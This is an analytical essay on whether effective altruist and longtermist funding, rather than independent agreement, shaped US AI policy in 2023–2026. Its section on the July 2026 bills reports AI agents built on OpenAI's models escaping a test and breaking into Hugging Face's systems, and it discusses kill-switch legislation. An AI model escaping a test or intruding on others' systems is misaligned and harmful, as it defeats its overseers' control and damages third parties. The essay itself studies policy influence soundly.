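Funders also choose whom to fund, and they often choose people who already agree with them. The Washington Examiner acknowledged this in its report on CSET's alumni in the Biden White House. If the Examiner is right, a grant explains why an analyst has a job in policy but not why she holds her opinions. The grant can still change what officials hear. If ten analysts hold ten different views and a donor pays three of them to work in Washington full time, no one's mind has changed, but those three views will come up more often in meetings.

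Sometimes two causes are each enough to produce a law alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a bill has no chance of passing by itself, a 70% chance after a disaster and a 60% chance after a campaign. If both happen and work independently, the bill's chance of passing is 1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 88%. The campaign adds 18 percentage points, but it would have added 60 without the disaster. If the disaster alone made the law certain, the campaign would add nothing, even with equally skillful organizers.

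### Who else was worried

Geoffrey Hinton is the best example of independent agreement. He helped invent the methods behind modern AI, so he could judge its progress without relying on a think tank. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but recent progress had changed his mind.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is a weaker case. He signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research in 2015, two years before his institute's Open Philanthropy grant. But he became a prominent voice on extinction only in 2023, after ChatGPT, and he was already one of the most cited scientists in the field. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, saw the same systems and thought the danger was exaggerated. So seeing the technology wasn't enough to make experts agree,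 and what each of them had read or whom he had talked to may have made a difference.

Security officials under Trump had little reason to help the movement. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump's order on AI and security asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order gave the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency a part in designing classified tests. The same month, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use, then lifted the controls a few weeks later. By September, according to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was accusing effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric". These officials mostly feared hacking, which overlaps with the movement's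 concerns but differs from the fear that AI will escape human control.

Sam Altman's call for licensing in May 2023 is much weaker evidence of independent agreement. Given OpenAI's past ties to Open Philanthropy, his view could have come from the movement, his own experience or commercial interest. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, so if the movement did persuade Altman, the effect either didn't last or didn't extend to state law.

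Polls have a similar problem. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini adds that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began its campaign against the movement, so the public wasn't simply following officials. But by 2026 Americans had been hearing about extinction from AI for years, in books, open letters and interviews that the movement helped to produce. A poll series that began before 2015 would be more useful.

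Organizations with other priorities also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, which signed alongside the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Teachers' unions and Christian leaders have many reasons of their own to distrust AI companies. But one signer can draft a statement and recruit the others, and the list of signers doesn't show whether that happened here.

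### Where the shared ideas came from

The movement's defenders, and some of its critics, reply that others could agree only because the movement had made the ideas available. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in October 2026, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously" (Khaleej Times). Hinton's change of mind makes that hard to believe. A weaker claim is more plausible: officials who became worried on their own found definitions, thresholds and draft rules already available, many of them written by longtermist-funded groups.

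In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how networks of experts shape policy. He studied "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognized expertise in a subject who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas thought they matter most when officials face a technical problem and are unsure even what their own interests are. The experts then define the problem and narrow the list of solutions. Some take government jobs, and their view of the problem becomes routine.

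In the same issue, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons. He argued that American strategists, some of them at RAND, worked out the theory of arms control years before Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Soviet negotiators eventually accepted much of the strategists' reasoning, though they had no reason to do what an American think tank wanted. A researcher who looked only at the negotiations would have seen two governments agreeing out of self-interest.

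AI policy fits Haas's account only in part. He expected an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes. People who work on AI risk share values and policy goals, but LeCun and others dispute their central causal claim, and their willingness to withdraw has not been tested. Haas's experts also drew their authority from settled science, whereas specialists on catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on a few donors.

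Ideas can also spread without a donor's help. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and became famous for warning that AI could kill everyone, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher widely read by effective altruists, published the book in 2014, a year before Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety. Coxon's fear is good evidence of the movement's intellectual influence, but not evidence that Moskovitz's money caused it.

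### Five tests

The most direct test is to find out what an official thought before anyone from the movement reached him. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote in the New York Times in January 2023 that AI frightened him and that the country needed an agency to regulate it. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction four months later. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from the same state, entered AI competitions as a teenager and earned a master's degree in AI (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). The two men led the House task force on AI in the last Congress, and Lieu cosponsored Obernolte's 2025 bill to protect AI whistleblowers (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Both probably would have wanted some federal rules without any think tank's influence. It is harder to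 tell from their records who shaped the details, because a congressman who already wants an AI agency may still get his ideas about its powers from someone else's memo. The test also misses contact that nobody recorded.

Another test looks for policy details that only the movement had proposed. In July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which the government would license private organizations to check AI developers' safety work. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that had backed a similar bill in California, says that it developed and championed this model. A system of competing licensed verifiers is far more specific than a call to test AI, so the match between the bill and Fathom's model is informative. However, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, had proposed licensing private regulators for AI in 2019.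 Fathom describes itself as independent, and its announcement names no donors. Even if the idea came from Fathom, crediting it to longtermist philanthropy would require tracing Fathom's funding.

A researcher can also check whether offices that had no contact with the movement adopted the policy anyway. If they adopted it as often as offices with contact, the contact probably didn't matter much. Every office in Washington has had some contact, but Trump's White House is a reasonable substitute because its officials attack the movement. It still asked for reviews of AI models before release, so such reviews must appeal to people who don't trust longtermists. The comparison is imperfect because the government's testing center began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, where Christiano had worked, and its methods may have stayed in use after the people who introduced them left.

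Losing a funder provides another test, because a policy that depends on a donor's money should weaken when the money disappears. FTX's collapse in November 2022 removed one of the largest donors and, as Khaleej Times reports, badly damaged the movement for several years. Yet Congress passed parts of the PREVENT Pandemics Act the next month, and in 2023 concern about AI risk reached the White House and the British prime minister. ChatGPT's release explains the timing of that concern better than the movement's fortunes do. But only part of the money had gone, because Open Philanthropy was still paying its grantees. A campaign can also influence policy before its funder fails, and the pandemic lobbyists had been trying to do so since 2021.

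The last test is whether a policy survives a change of government. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its reporting rules, and kept some chip controls while loosening others, but model testing continued. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the White House was even considering an independent body to vet new models. Testing evidently has support beyond the Biden officials who set it up. Its survival can still be a sign of influence, because longtermist-funded groups deliberately court both parties and might have built that support. Revocation doesn't prove that a rule lacked independent support either, because new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders.

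### How much a match should count

None of these tests is decisive, so it helps to estimate how far each result should change our minds, as with the matches between RAND's requests and Biden's order. Suppose again that influence and convergence start out equally likely. If we find that the policy contains a particular idea, the updated probability of influence is

P(influence | idea) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

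where *a* is the chance of seeing the idea if the movement influenced the official, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if the official reached the policy independently. The formula is this simple only because the starting odds are even.

| Idea in the policy | Chance under influence (*a*) | Chance under convergence (*b*) | Probability of influence if present | Probability of influence if absent |
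|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as testing AI models | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Distinctive, such as an unusual licensing scheme | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Finding the generic idea raises the estimated probability of influence only from 50% to 56%, because an independent official would probably have wanted it too. Finding the distinctive idea raises it to about 86%. The last column shows that the absence of the generic idea lowers the estimate more than its presence raises it, because an official who had been listening to the movement would be unlikely to leave out something so ordinary.

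The result depends on the starting odds and on the guess for *b*. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion of influence should end up at 60% after finding the distinctive idea. If the idea turns out to have other authors, *b* goes up, and raising it from 10% to 30% cuts the 86% to 67%. Hadfield and Clark's earlier proposal weakens Fathom's claim by roughly that much.

Critics often cite many generic matches instead. If each match were 90% likely with influence and 70% likely without it, ten independent matches would raise the probability of influence from 50% to 92%. But such matches are rarely independent, for the same reason that Alstott's two requests on synthetic DNA were likely to succeed or fail together.

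### The bills of July 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had done it, and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test.

Bills followed within days. On July 21 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to set up pre-deployment testing of advanced models and voluntary reporting of incidents. On July 23 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down (Ted Lieu's office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The secretary of homeland security could order a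 shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, also on July 23.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, describes these bills as the start of a premeditated campaign. It says effective altruists used Coxon's resignation, the attack, and an open letter from AI company employees to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

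The attack was enough to prompt a response without a campaign. A company's software had done something that would be a crime if a person did it, and Lieu cited the incident when he announced his bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, argued that the breach didn't justify a mandatory kill switch, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction. Opponents have criticized the bill both as hasty and, in the Review, as long planned, and these criticisms are hard to reconcile.

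People with quite different aims moved just as fast. On July 27 Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others announced an alliance to build open security tools, citing the same attack as proof that defenders need them. Four days later a group of watchdog organizations asked Congress to investigate. A fast response is therefore not, by itself, a sign of hidden coordination.

Most of the FRONTIER Act's text existed before the attack, so it can't have been a response to it. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors drew the text from their broader Great American AI Act. They had released that 269-page draft on June 4, five weeks before the attack, and later split it into 11 bills for different committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Review mentions only that Obernolte introduced an "amended version"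 on July 23, which makes the bill look more like part of a reaction to the attack than it was.

The text of the Kill Switch Act fits the attack badly. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's admission, so they or someone else had probably drafted much of it earlier, with other dangers in mind.

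SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored in 2024, already included a duty to be able to shut a model down. Several advocacy groups, including ControlAI and the AI Policy Network, backed Lieu's bill when he introduced it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. In the 1980s, the political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern, in which advocates keep proposals ready for years and wait for an event that makes politicians want one. The attack better explains why the bill appeared in July, and earlier advocacy may explain some of its contents. A draft dated before July 21, with the names of the people who commented on it, would show how much of the bill came from that advocacy.

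Neither bill had become law by late November. Lieu's was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and he hoped to pass it before the new Congress began in January. So even if the Review were right about the coordination, it would have shown influence over the agenda but not yet over policy.

### The employees' letter

On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Review misdescribes this as a call for the government to slow down AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, some signers doubted whether such tools would work, and one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but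 signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported at the time that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. This was coordination, but it was public. The question is whether the organizers changed anyone's opinion or only collected signatures from people who already agreed.

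Signature rates suggest a mix of influence and independent agreement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi relayed a count that compared signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Anthropic has the closest ties to the movement, and its staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. But this could again be selection, since people who worry about AI may choose to work at Anthropic. The 549 signers from OpenAI and Google also slightly outnumbered Anthropic's 546, so the letter wasn't only Anthropic's project. Thezvi, who strongly supported the letter, called the case for signing "rather overdetermined".

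### Checking the affiliations

The Review's evidence of coordination consists mostly of ties between people and organizations in the movement. Its claims vary a lot in quality.

- *Encode AI's funders.* The Review says that Encode gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, gives a figure of $516,000 that the fund recommended for Encode in 2025, so that tie is probably real. The Review is wrong to say that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both funders. He finances the fund, but he was only one of the institute's founders and doesn't run it.
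- *Page Hedley of Guidelight.* The Review reports that he spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, in 2024 and 2025. If so, he has clear ties to the movement. It adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund had collapsed more than a year before he arrived.
- *Steven Adler of Guidelight.* The Review says that he worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which it describes as the creation of an effective altruist. This is mistaken about his job. He was a fellow there, according to Roots of Progress' *Steven Adler*, and had spent four years at OpenAI, where he led tests for dangerous capabilities. The fellowship is a writing program that picks from several hundred open applications a year, and its organizers want to build a "progress movement" (Roots of Progress).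 Adler also called the race to build advanced AI a "very risky gamble" in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so his concern predates the attack by about 18 months.
- *Adler's political donation.* The Review says that he gave to a political committee that Anthropic's money supports. This would show that he and Anthropic back some of the same candidates, which is weak evidence of a tie to effective altruism.
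- *METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack.* METR did begin inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive has said that Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators the Review names, used to work at Open Philanthropy. These ties are solid. The Review's claims about the other two investigators' earlier jobs at effective altruist groups are plausible, but it cites no documents for them.
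- *Lieu and Obernolte.* The Review says that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among Obernolte's. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so such rankings normally combine employees' gifts with those of a company's political committee. The donations are a fair thing to disclose. But Obernolte had been seeking federal rules for years, and Lieu had wanted them since at least 2023.

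The Review also counts Effective Altruism Forum accounts, which anyone can open, and researchers' former romantic partners, who have no bearing on a technical report.

The Review missed some stronger evidence. MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)* shows that a Guidelight researcher had worked with GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and with the research group Forethought. The movement's ties to the letter's organizers are therefore real, and may be closer than the Review reported.

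But ties like these are common among people who work on AI safety, whether or not they are coordinating. Suppose that investigators chosen as part of a plot would certainly have had such a tie, and that investigators chosen for their expertise would have had one 90% of the time. Finding the tie would then raise a 50% probability of a plot to only 53%. The ties do show that the field's main donors had paid for much of the available expertise by the time OpenAI needed someone to examine its agents. This is the kind of influence Haas described, and it doesn't require anyone to have planned that summer's events.

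### Coxon's resignation

The evidence of coordination is strongest for Coxon's resignation on September 8. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his announcement from an account with no followers. Within 15 minutes of the post, three prominent advocates had shared it, including Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that a program officer at Coefficient Giving was the 14th person to share it, and that Good Ventures had given Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. Townhall is a conservative outlet hostile to his cause, but its account of the early reposts matches the Review's.

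When a Fox News host asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon answered "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, later reported that a communications firm had been arranging interviews for him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires had reviewed an email in which the firm tried to book one for September 9. The firm's past clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for two decades, but also the longtermism critic Timnit Gebru, so hiring it doesn't by itself show that someone belongs to the movement. Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

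Both accounts can be largely true. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, a critical essay, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) concludes that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt and that an organized network promoted them. The evidence that the publicity was arranged is good, though Coxon's answer on Fox is hard to reconcile with it. But sources in politics ordinarily give newspapers advance interviews with professional help, and doing so doesn't show that anyone recruited Coxon to resign, or that the attack, the letter and the resignation were parts of one plan. Amuse on X, which argues strongly for a network, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

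The Review lists 27 members of Congress who shared Coxon's announcement, which would allow a better test than any it ran. If 15 of the 535 members had hosted a Horizon fellow, we would expect about 0.8 of them among the 27 by chance (27 × 15 ÷ 535). Finding five or six would suggest that contact with the movement made members more likely to spread its message. A researcher would still have to rule out that the fellows had gone to members already worried about AI.
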